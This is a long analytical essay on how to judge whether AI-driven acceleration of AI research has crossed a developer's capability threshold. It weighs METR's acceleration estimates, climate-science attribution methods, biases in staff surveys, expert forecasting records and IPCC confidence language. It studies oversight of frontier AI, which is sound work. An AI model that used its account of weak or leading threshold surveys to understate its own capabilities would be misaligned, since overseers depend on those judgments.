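METR's estimate could still be right despite this objection, because the 80% refers to October 2026, a year after the speedup began. Reasoning training might have started the acceleration, and AI assistance might have sustained it as the easier discoveries ran out. This would require AI assistance to have largely replaced reasoning training as the cause while the overall rate stayed about the same. That is possible, but it is more complicated than nostalgebraist's explanation, and the public evidence gives little reason to prefer it.

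#### Predictions from researchers' productivity

Brinsa reports that Anthropic's employees disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

The 12-fold uplift that staff reported is the average answer in informal Slack polls, where employees voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. Kwa (2026) instead started from Anthropic's report that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the code was as good and as concise as before, all of Kwa's economic models imply that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

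Cotra's simple model, in which labor and experiments matter equally, can turn these figures into predictions. If AI multiplies research labor by L, algorithms improve √L times as fast. In Anthropic's example, algorithms and training compute contribute equally to progress, so the acceleration factor is (1 + √L)/2. A twofold increase in labor gives a factor of 1.2, and a 12-fold increase gives 2.2.

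METR's 1.9 is within this range, but the range is so wide that the agreement means little. The 12-fold figure alone would give predictions from 1.6 to 3.3 if the exponent on labor were between 0.3 and 0.7 instead of 0.5. These predictions would also be lower if they accounted for the growing difficulty of new discoveries.

### Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold

An acceleration factor of 1.9 is the old rate, 1, plus an excess of 0.9. If AI caused 80% of the excess, it added 0.72, so the factor attributable to AI is 1.72. More generally, if the total acceleration factor is A and AI caused a share s of the excess, the factor attributable to AI is 1 + s(A − 1).

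| Total acceleration factor | If AI caused 50% of the excess | If AI caused 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (all developers included) | 1.20 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 (METR's main estimate) | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 2.8 (top of the 95% interval) | 1.90 | 2.44 |

If the threshold required AI alone to double the rate, Anthropic would probably still be below it. The total factor would have to reach 2.25 if AI accounted for 80% of the increase, or 3 if it accounted for 50%, and 3 is outside METR's interval.

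The policy requires only that the total rate double and that automation plausibly be a substantial cause. The figure to compare with 2 is therefore 1.9, close enough that small changes in the baseline could determine whether the rate counts as doubled.

METR's baseline may be too low for Anthropic's rule, which requires a comparison with the company's fastest extended progress without significant help from AI. Brinsa notes that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025. If its fastest earlier rate was 20% above METR's baseline, the factor would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6 (1.9 / 1.2).

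The rule also requires a comparison with the rate that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. It is more natural to read this expected rate as a continuation of the old trend. If it instead included the effects of recent hiring and other non-AI causes, it would be 1.18 times the old rate on METR's figures (1 plus 20% of 0.9), and the factor would again be about 1.6. But the first half of the test would then already exclude the effects of extra staff and compute, and there would be little reason for the second half to mention them.

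Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted report, wrote on November 6 that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. The attribution part of this reading is hard to dispute, because the policy requires only that the attribution be plausible. Even a share somewhat below half could be substantial. The acceleration must also seem likely to increase, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to prevent this over the next year.

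The doubling is less certain. The published scores alone don't establish it, but most of METR's team thought a factor of about 2 was likely after seeing the private evidence. The policy also lets Anthropic act on an expected doubling, as it did when it declared the threshold met on November 10. Cotra's reading is therefore reasonable, though a careful reader of only the public evidence could have concluded that Anthropic was just short of the threshold.

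### What transfers from climate science

The IPCC's three conditions for attribution are useful for AI because they separate questions that a single figure such as 80% combines. Anthropic's acceleration probably meets the first condition, that the change be detectable. It meets the second, that the change be consistent with the expected effect of the proposed cause, only because the expected effect is so vague. On the public evidence, it doesn't meet the third, that the change be inconsistent with other plausible causes. METR has ruled out faster growth in training compute, but hiring, experiment compute and reasoning training remain possible causes. A climate scientist would not yet attribute the acceleration to AI, but Anthropic can do so under its own policy, which sets a lower standard.

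The methods climate scientists use to meet these conditions transfer less well. These scientists can use the laws of physics to simulate a world without human influence. There is no comparable simulation of Anthropic without AI, and the simple formulas for research productivity contain exponents that nobody has measured well. Climate scientists can also list nearly everything that could warm a planet, but a new training method that nobody had listed beforehand could speed up AI progress.

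The AI record is also very short. METR compared 19 months of progress with the following 12. The acceleration of global warming took about a decade to detect even in the most favorable temperature record, and the units of temperature don't change as the planet warms. AI progress is much faster relative to measurement error, so detection doesn't have to take as long, but each year adds only a few generations of models.

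#### Causes that rise together

Regression can separate two causes only if they leave different patterns in the data, and the likely causes of Anthropic's acceleration tend to grow together. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for the staff and compute that help produce better models. Todd describes this cycle in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and puts Anthropic's revenue growth at about tenfold a year.

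Suppose researchers predict that AI assistance should have added 0.7 to the acceleration factor and extra experiment compute should have added 0.5, but they observe a total increase of 0.9. Scaling the AI prediction by 1.0 and the compute prediction by 0.4 gives 0.9, and so does scaling them by about 0.57 and 1.0. AI accounts for 78% of the increase in the first case and 44% in the second, and measuring the total more precisely would not show which is correct.

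Researchers need an equivalent of the stratosphere, where greenhouse gases and the sun have opposite effects. The separate stages of AI development might provide one, because AI assistance should greatly shorten the time it takes to write code for an experiment, while extra compute should mainly shorten the time it takes to run the experiment. METR saw separate data on different stages of training, but its public report gives no acceleration figures for them.

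### Evidence that could separate the causes

AI researchers can run trials in which some people work without AI, and they can compare developers. Climate scientists have neither option, because they have only one planet and cannot experiment on it.

#### Withdrawing AI at random

A randomized trial is the closest equivalent to a control run for AI research, but people have become reluctant to take part. METR's first trial found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers take 20% longer on their tasks in early 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025. Many developers would not join because they did not want to work without AI. If the people who benefit most from AI don't join, the trial will underestimate its effect. Becker and colleagues had also cut the pay from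 $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who took part, and they could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once.

An AI company could assign employees to work without AI for a few weeks instead of asking for volunteers, but this would slow its research while its competitors continued. Withholding only the newest model, as METR did in its pilot with Claude Fable 5, is more practical. If researchers repeated such trials for each new generation of models, they could multiply the gains together to estimate the total benefit since AI began to help, although the errors would compound.

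Any such trial measures how much faster people finish particular tasks. To estimate the effect on the company's progress, researchers would still need to know how much discovery speeds up when labor improves. In April 2026, METR also tried a more direct approach, classifying the human and AI contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Counting contributions can overstate how much AI sped up progress, because a person might have found the same improvement a week later if the AI had not.

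#### Comparing developers

nostalgebraist's argument is an informal comparison between developers, and it suggests a clear test. OpenAI already had its speedup from reasoning training in 2024. If AI assistance now accelerates research substantially, OpenAI should have a second speedup once its own researchers rely heavily on AI. If it doesn't, Anthropic's acceleration probably came mostly from something else.

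The comparison would be imperfect because every leading developer uses AI, so none can serve as an untreated control. The developers also differ in other ways. In the spring of 2026, Todd put OpenAI's revenue growth at only three to four times a year, so it may have had less new money for experiments. Differences in timing would still help if evaluators knew when each company's staff got access to each model, how much they used it, and how quickly headcount and experiment compute grew. Companies already have most of this information and could share it with an evaluator in confidence.

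#### Predicting the pattern in advance

Researchers can also write down what each explanation predicts before the next scores arrive, since almost any explanation can fit a short record after the fact. Mowshowitz reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's estimate was far higher, which is a reason to take the result more seriously than if everyone had expected it, but the discrepancy doesn't show what caused the result.

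The explanations above lead to different expectations for the next year:

| Explanation | Anthropic's rate of progress | What else should happen |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistance | Keeps increasing as models improve | OpenAI speeds up a second time |
| Late reasoning training | Stays near its new level | OpenAI has no second speedup |
| One-time jump | Returns to about 15 points a year | New models improve on Mythos at the old rate |
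| Experiment compute | Rises and falls with growth in that compute | Other developers gain when they make similar increases |

Some of these predictions are easy to tell apart. After six months, a trend of 29 points a year would be seven points ahead of the old trend, about four times the gap between the paired models on METR's graph. Others would take longer to distinguish. dprkay's mixture of a jump and a steeper trend implies about 25 points a year, which would be only two points behind the 29-point trend after six months. Anyone who repeated the comparison after every new model would also need to correct for repeated testing, as Vera-Valdés did with the temperature records.

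Anthropic gave METR forecasts for a future model but kept them out of the public report. METR could hold those forecasts under seal and, with Anthropic's permission, publish how accurate they were once the model was finished. That would give outsiders some evidence of whether Anthropic understands what causes its progress, without revealing its methods to competitors.

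## Whether expert judgment can tell that a threshold has been reached

When tests cannot settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, developers fall back on the judgment of people who know the model well. Anthropic did this in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6. The company needed to rule out that the model could replace an entry-level researcher, but the model had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

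### Anthropic's survey of 16 employees

The most important question in Anthropic's survey of 16 people was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools. Eleven chose the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic messaged the five who didn't and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or thought less of the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

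METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the survey on whether the model could soon replace a researcher provided little evidence about the level of risk. The most serious problem was that the lowest answer covered everything from 0% to just under 50%. Anthropic could have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold whether every respondent thought the chance was 1% or 45%.

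The survey's wording also leaned toward a reassuring answer. The key question was in a table about the capabilities of an entry-level researcher "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months, although the introduction neutrally described the survey as one of the company's main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out. METR considered the wording a minor issue, along with the small number of respondents.

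METR also called the follow-ups a minor issue. Employees might feel more pressure to play down the risk in a conversation than on a form, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it read. Anthropic also followed up only with the five whose answers were alarming. If some of them had misunderstood the threshold, some of the other eleven might have too. Correcting only the alarming answers would make the result more reassuring even if misunderstandings were equally common in both groups.

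One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no. METR dropped the objection from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. An accurate summary would say that, after follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not directly answer.

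Even a correct answer about whether a model could fully replace researchers would have missed part of the danger. METR points out that AI could do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction of the research. Progress could then speed up enormously without full replacement.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own evaluations and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated an important field. Without that outside evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review but did not, which is some reason to believe that METR was free to criticize.

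Most of the outside evidence did not exist when Anthropic made its decision, so it could confirm the staff's judgment later but could not have replaced it.

### How well people judge AI's effect on their own work

The same 16 employees also estimated how much Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity. According to SmarterX, their answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with an average of 152%. The highest answer implies a productivity multiplier about six times the lowest. Some of that gap must reflect real differences between jobs, but the survey doesn't show how much of it is error.

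METR had reason to suspect a good deal of error in developers' estimates of how much AI helps them. In its early-2025 trial, AI slowed down the 16 developers, but they estimated afterwards that it had cut their completion time by 20%, according to a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. They made this mistake about work they had just finished, in projects they knew well.

That result is out of date as a measure of AI tools. In the follow-up trial begun in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that developers who had also taken part in the first trial needed 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits it was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. The true benefit was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part, as Becker and colleagues described.

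Developers said in early 2025 that AI made them faster, when it did not, and they said the same in late 2025, when it probably did. Their reports would therefore not have shown when the change happened, which institutions need to know to recognize that a threshold has been crossed.

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. It asked how much more value they created with AI, rather than how much faster they worked, because the two can differ. For example, a researcher may use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken too long to be worth building by hand. AI saves a huge amount of time on that task, but the dashboard may not be worth much.

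O'Reilly's *Coding Was Never a Bottleneck* puts the reported gains in value at 1.4-fold to 2-fold and notes that METR's researchers reported the lowest gains of any group. It suggests their estimates were lower because they knew best how easily people overestimate the benefit. That is plausible, though METR's work may also be harder to speed up than most.

Developers' self-reports contain some information about which tasks AI speeds up most, even if they are poor measures of how large the speedup is. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's follow-up trial, estimates that AI sped up the average task by 6%, and by 12% for tasks that developers had predicted would go substantially faster with AI.

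A company could make better use of staff surveys by asking employees which tasks a new model does better than the last one, since they seem to be able to make that comparison. It could then run a small trial on some of those tasks to measure the size of the gain.

### The record of expert forecasts

Anthropic was partly asking for a forecast, since its question concerned what the model could do after three more months of work on its tools. Forecasts are useful for judging how far to trust experts, because they can eventually be checked against what happened.

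The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Most participants thought AI would not match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

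The blog post *AI and Biological Risk* reports that o3 scored 43.8% on the test, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. So the win that the forecasters missed was large and clear.

The error mattered because the same experts expected this milestone to raise the risk of a deadly epidemic. Their median estimate of the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI reached the milestone. Anyone who trusted both their forecast of the date and their risk estimates would have planned for the lower risk until at least 2030, although by the experts' own reasoning the higher risk applied almost at once.

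The 68 forecasters had little information to go on, and an inexpensive test turned out to be better evidence than their informed opinions. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the researchers ran this test, which compared models with the team of virologists, only after seeing how much weight the forecasters gave to the milestone.

Experts have also made the opposite mistake. Before the results of the laboratory trial with 153 novices came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict them for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The typical forecaster expected AI to help far more than it did. The actual success rates were 6.6% without AI and 5.2% with it. The 17 virologists were furthest off, with median predictions of 30% and 40%, and the superforecasters were closest, at 8% and 16%.

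However, thresholds for biological weapons usually concern uplift, or how much AI improves someone's chance of success, and the ranking changes on that measure. The virologists' median forecasts imply that AI would make success 1.3 times as likely, while the superforecasters' imply a doubling. The observed ratio was 0.79, so the virologists were closer. They overestimated novices' general ability more than AI's effect. The groups were small and the trial's result was very uncertain, so neither ranking is secure, but a company that chose judges for their accuracy on one question could easily choose the wrong people for another.

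In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts of AI progress with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most, predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, but it had reached 94% by September.

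Shorter-term forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared predictions for the end of 2025 with the results and found that the median prediction was close on most benchmarks. The exception was Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the forecasters' predictions were 20 percentage points too low.

| Question | Typical forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
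| When AI would match a top team of virologists on a written test | After 2030 | By April 2025 |
| Share of novices with AI who would complete the core laboratory tasks | 27% | 5.2% |
| Best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Best score at the end of 2025 on OSWorld, a test of computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| When METR's 80% time horizon would reach three hours | End of 2026 | April 2026 |
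| When AI would solve an open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 | By October 2026 |

In most of these errors, people underestimated AI on problems with checkable answers or, in the one good trial available, overestimated how much it helps amateurs with hands-on work. If this pattern holds, experts will tend to declare a crossing too late when a threshold resembles a written test and too early when it depends on practical help. The evidence for the second tendency is weak because it comes from a single laboratory trial, especially since the participants had so little training in using AI.

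Todd explains his mistakes by saying that in early 2025 he could not tell whether a recent speedup would last, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was a sensible way to handle the uncertainty, but forecasters who do this will predict a threshold too late whenever the faster trend is real.

### How many independent judges 16 people are worth

Averaging many opinions helps because people make different mistakes, and the mistakes partly cancel out. Mistakes that everyone shares do not. Suppose the error in one judge's estimate has a variance of σ², and a fraction ρ of that variance comes from causes that affect all the judges alike. The rest is particular to each person. Averaging n judges divides the individual part by n but leaves the shared part as it was, so the variance of the average is

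ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

If the judges were independent, the variance would be σ²/n. The number of independent judges who would do as well as the real group is therefore

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The fraction ρ is also the correlation between any two judges' errors. With 16 judges and a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 16 / 8.5, or about 1.9 independent judges. The same formula reduced 300 repeated test runs to about 69 independent ones.

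Nobody has measured the correlation among the judgments of the 16 Anthropic employees. If it were 0.1, they would count as 6.4 independent judges, and if it were 0.3, as 2.9. There are reasons to expect a fairly high correlation. They work for the same company, use the same model with the same tools, and talk to one another about it. They also all read the same survey, so if its wording favored a reassuring answer, it could have biased all of them in the same direction.

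METR recommended both a larger sample and more neutral wording. If the correlation is near 0.5, the wording matters much more than the sample size. As the number of judges grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so a thousand employees with a correlation of 0.5 would be worth only two independent ones. The mathematics forecast in the table came from more than 1,000 AI researchers, and its median was still 28 years too late.

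Finding judges with different sources of error helps more. Suppose the 16 people came from four organizations, four from each, with a correlation of 0.5 between colleagues and 0.1 between people at different organizations. They would then be worth about 4.3 independent judges, more than twice as many as before, without taking more of people's time. But outsiders usually have less access to the newest models, which makes each of them a worse judge. METR was especially skeptical that people who had spent little time with a model could estimate the most it could do.

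The formula also covers only errors that differ from expert to expert. If every expert consulted, inside the company or out, tends to underestimate AI, the average will be too low however many organizations they come from. The only remedy is to compare their past answers with the truth.

### Structured ways of asking experts

Researchers have developed several methods for getting better judgments from a group, most of them for fields such as nuclear safety and volcanology, where data are scarce and mistakes have serious consequences.

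#### Delphi rounds

In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer the same questions over several rounds. They first answer alone and anonymously. An organizer then shows everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons behind them, and each expert can revise their answers. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing much.

The Delphi method would have avoided the worst feature of Anthropic's follow-up, because all 16 people would have looked again at the definition of the threshold, including those whose first answer was reassuring. They would also have seen the arguments of the five who disagreed without names attached, so nobody would have had to contradict a manager.

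Forecasters may converge because they copy each other. Parry and colleagues surveyed 65 of their 77 forecasters again after showing them the trial's results and one another's predictions. Their estimates of outbreak risk moved much closer together, and there is no way to tell how much of that came from the evidence and how much from the other forecasts. When asked what share of novices with AI would succeed in a 2026 repeat of the trial with newer models, half of them gave answers between 6% and 7.5%. But the original trial had four successes among 77 participants, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 2% to 13%, even before allowing for better models. Close agreement on a best guess is a poor guide to how far off that guess might be. Organizers should therefore keep the independent first-round answers and report their spread along with the final result.

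#### Weighting by past performance

Roger Cooke, a mathematician, proposed giving more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers. For each question, an expert gives three numbers: one the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one it is equally likely to be above or below, and one it has a 5% chance of exceeding. The organizer then checks how often the truth fell into each of the four ranges formed by these numbers.

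With 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should on average see one answer fall below the lowest number, nine between the lowest and the middle, nine between the middle and the highest, and one above the highest. Suppose an overconfident expert instead has five in each range. Cooke's method measures the mismatch with

2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

where N is the number of questions, sᵢ is the share of answers that fell into range i and pᵢ is the share expected. Here the result is 20.4. Comparing it with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom shows that a truly well-calibrated expert would do this badly only about once in 7,000 times. That probability is the expert's calibration score. The organizer multiplies it by a measure of how narrow, and therefore informative, the expert's ranges are. The overconfident expert would end up with practically no influence, however senior.

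Similarly, Parry and colleagues ranked their forecasters on 12 questions from the trial. The best 15 were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists. Before learning the results, these 15 put the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group. The difference is small relative to the disagreement within the group, where the middle half of estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%.

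An AI developer could test its experts' judgment more easily than most organizations, because its evaluators produce new results every week. Staff who have used a new model could predict its scores before the evaluators run it on 20 tasks. After a few rounds, the company would know whose judgment to trust and in which direction the group tends to err. Predicting test scores is easier than judging whether a model could replace a colleague, so a bad record would be a strong reason to discount someone's judgment about the threshold, though a good record would not guarantee that the judgment is right.

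#### Asking for probabilities

The simplest improvement is to let people give a probability. METR suggested that Anthropic either add an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or accept any percentage. Suppose eleven people had answered 5% and the other five 60%. The average would have been 22%, too high to conclude that the staff had ruled the threshold out. Numerical answers also make it easier to check people's accuracy later. If a group gives a 10% chance to each of many separate events, about a tenth of them should happen, whereas almost any outcome is compatible with a series of "under 50%" answers.

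Grouping 2%, 10% and 49% into a single category discards whatever people know about the differences between them. Percentages can suggest more knowledge than people have, and someone who has never thought about the difference between 2% and 10% may pick one almost at random. That is a reason to train people and check their answers rather than to replace percentages with broad categories.

### Whether any event will produce agreement

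Better surveys will not help much if experts refuse to say that a danger has arrived until everyone else does. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that experts will do this. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can. Yudkowsky predicted that no event before AGI arrived would make it common knowledge that AGI was close, meaning that everyone would know it and know that everyone else knew it too.

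Yudkowsky starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Of eight groups of three students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. People looked to see whether the others were worried, while trying not to look worried themselves. Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, and that it works mainly by letting people leave without embarrassment.

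He thinks the evidence for AGI will always be ambiguous. When a machine does something that seemed to require real intelligence, people learn partly that machines have improved and partly that the task was easier than they had thought. After Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, it was mostly right to conclude that chess was easier than people had thought. Skeptics can say the same about every later achievement, so they never have to accept one as proof of AGI.

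Yudkowsky does not expect experts to see such a threshold coming. He cites Enrico Fermi, who in 1939 was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky also cites a survey of AI researchers whose combined forecast gave even odds that machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people within 121 years. Researchers asked about every *task* gave a figure of 44 years. One reader replied that the occupations group had first answered questions about a series of increasingly hard jobs, which may have led them to put the last one very late. Either way, the phrasing and order of the questions changed the answer by decades, so the leading phrases in Anthropic's survey may have mattered more than METR's label of "minor" implies.

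Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, agrees that fear of embarrassment makes people too slow to respond to danger but doubts that they need an alarm. Real fire alarms often fail to make anyone leave. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed in their seats even though an alarm was also ringing. Grace thinks concern usually grows gradually, as evidence accumulates and a few people risk looking foolish by speaking up, which makes it easier for the next person to do so. A reader's summary of Grace's essay *Beyond fire alarms* lists climate change, the ozone hole and nuclear weapons among the risks that people came to take seriously without any single moment of alarm.

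Events since then support parts of both arguments. Anthropic activated its protections against biological weapons without proof that any model had crossed the threshold, and OpenAI paused its largest training run because of a suspicion. As Grace would predict, both companies responded to warning signs without waiting for proof. But Todd reports that by October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics, decades earlier than researchers had typically forecast. Well-informed people also still disagree about whether AI research has passed Anthropic's threshold for acceleration.

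Grace's account is weakest on speed. Concern about the climate had decades to build, while the time horizons METR measures double every few months. Grace concedes that the gradual process "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge". If a warning takes even two years to go from embarrassing to respectable, models will have improved enormously by then.

A capability threshold only requires the people who made a commitment to accept that its condition holds. That is less than the agreement Yudkowsky had in mind, in which the world accepts that AGI is near. A threshold can also give a cautious person something to point to besides their own worry, as Grace thinks alarms sometimes do in practice. An engineer who says "the model scored above the line we set in March" takes much less social risk than one who says "I think this model is dangerous".

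That advantage disappears if the trigger is a survey of opinion. Anthropic knew which five employees had given the alarming answers, because it messaged them. Each was in roughly the same position as the student in the smoky room, because eleven colleagues were calm and their employer was asking whether they were sure. Anonymous answers would remove most of that pressure, and an outside organizer could still ask all 16 follow-up questions without telling Anthropic who had said what.

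## Consensus statements with stated levels of confidence

Readers may misunderstand the words experts use to express a judgment. "Likely" means 60% to one person and 90% to another. The IPCC tries to prevent this with calibrated language, in which each term stands for a fixed range of probability or a defined level of confidence. It has used versions of this language since 2001 for findings that many governments and companies had reason to dispute.

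### The IPCC's two scales

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two scales for all three IPCC working groups to use, partly because the groups had used terms for uncertainty inconsistently in their 2007 reports.

The first scale expresses confidence in a finding. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then choose one of five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". No formula connects the ratings to the level, but better evidence and closer agreement should go with higher confidence. Evidence is usually most robust when several independent lines of good research support the same conclusion.

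The second scale is for likelihood, which is a probability:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | Above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so a finding with a probability of 97% is both "likely" and "extremely likely", although the second term is more informative.

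The IPCC needs separate scales for likelihood and confidence because two estimates can give the same probability with very different evidence behind them. If a laboratory has tossed a coin thousands of times and found it fair, the chance of heads is 50%, and confidence in that figure is very high. For a bent coin that nobody has tossed, 50% may also be the best guess, but confidence in it is low. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they simply don't know, because readers would think the probability was well established.

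Authors should give a likelihood only if their confidence is high or very high. With weaker evidence, they may be able to give only a range, an order of magnitude or the direction of a change, together with a level of confidence. If scientists barely understand the process, authors report only the state of the evidence and the degree of agreement.

Some of the other rules would have helped with Anthropic's survey of 16 employees. As in the first round of a Delphi survey, authors should consider writing down their own judgments before the group discusses them. They should consider giving the chance of an outcome alongside the chance of its opposite, since a 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving. Each finding needs a "traceable account" of the evidence and reasoning behind it. If one finding depends on another, as a claim about what caused a change depends on the claim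 that the change happened, authors rate the two separately. Where the evidence is overwhelming, they may state the finding as fact.

### From "discernible" to "unequivocal"

The IPCC's findings on human influence show how such language can follow the evidence over decades. In 1995, before it had a common scale for stating confidence, the IPCC wrote that "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate". Scientists had recently added the cooling effect of sulfate pollution to their climate models, which brought the simulated patterns of warming closer to the observed ones. They could not yet say how much of the warming people had caused.

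By 2001, climate scientists had a longer temperature record, reconstructions of earlier centuries, and fingerprint studies that used several models and methods. The IPCC concluded that greenhouse gases had likely caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years, where "likely" then meant a 66–90% chance.

The 2007 report raised this to "very likely", or more than 90%. Many more models had simulated the century with and without human influence, and researchers had detected that influence in the oceans and on individual continents. They had also found errors in satellite and balloon records that explained much of an apparent conflict between warming at the surface and higher up.

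In 2013 the IPCC judged it "extremely likely" that people had caused more than half of the warming since 1951. Its best estimate was that they had caused roughly all of it, so the true share could be less than half only if that estimate was far too high.

In 2021, the IPCC called it "unequivocal" that people had warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. By then the warming signal had grown for another decade, and the best estimate of human-caused warming by 2010–2019, 1.07°C, closely matched the observed 1.06°C.

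As the stated probability rose from about two thirds to 100%, the claim also changed. The 1995 finding was that some human influence was visible. The 2001 and 2007 findings were about greenhouse gases alone, and the 2013 finding was about all human influences together, including pollution that cools the planet. The 2021 claim is weaker than the 2013 one, and so easier to be certain of, because it doesn't specify how much of the warming people caused. An AI company that reports on a threshold every few months could make its reports easier to compare by repeating the same sentence and changing only the probability.

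### How readers interpret the terms

Readers may not understand a word the way a guidance note defines it. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por gave more than 200 volunteers sentences from the 2007 IPCC report and asked what probability each one conveyed. Some volunteers could look at the IPCC's table of definitions, and others read sentences with the numbers written in. People's answers differed widely and often fell outside the official ranges. They also varied with people's opinions about climate change, so readers could interpret the words to fit what they already believed.

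A larger study, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, suggests that the problem isn't limited to Americans or to English. Budescu, Por and colleagues collected 25 samples of people in 24 countries, who read the statements in 17 languages. Readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. One statement called it "very likely" that heat waves and heavy rain would become more frequent. According to Fordham University, only a small minority gave a probability above 90%, as the IPCC intended, and the vast majority put it at around 70%. To that majority, the prediction seemed at least three times as likely to be wrong as the IPCC meant.

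Putting the numbers beside the words helped most with the extreme terms, doubling the share of readers who understood them as intended. But most readers could still misunderstand a term that only a small minority had understood before.

Budescu (2016) later proposed that IPCC authors also be free to narrow a term's range when their evidence allows. If "likely" meant 60–85% by default, for example, they could write "likely (65–75%)". This would be especially useful near a threshold, where the difference between 35% and 60% matters and the IPCC has one term for both.

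Mastrandrea and colleagues also mention that readers may interpret the same term differently depending on how serious the outcome is. For example, readers may take "unlikely" to mean one probability when the subject is rain and another when it is a catastrophe. Most statements about capability thresholds concern possible catastrophes, so they need numbers even more than climate findings do.

### Whether consensus makes reports too cautious

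Authors can also choose a weaker term than their evidence supports. Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues argued in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint and skepticism, so they ask for more evidence for an alarming result than for a dull one. Public accusations of alarmism strengthen the habit.

The 2007 IPCC report projected that sea level would rise 18–59 cm by the end of the century, but the range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica. The report explained that this process wasn't understood well enough to put a number on it. A reader who saw only the range would have treated the missing part as zero.

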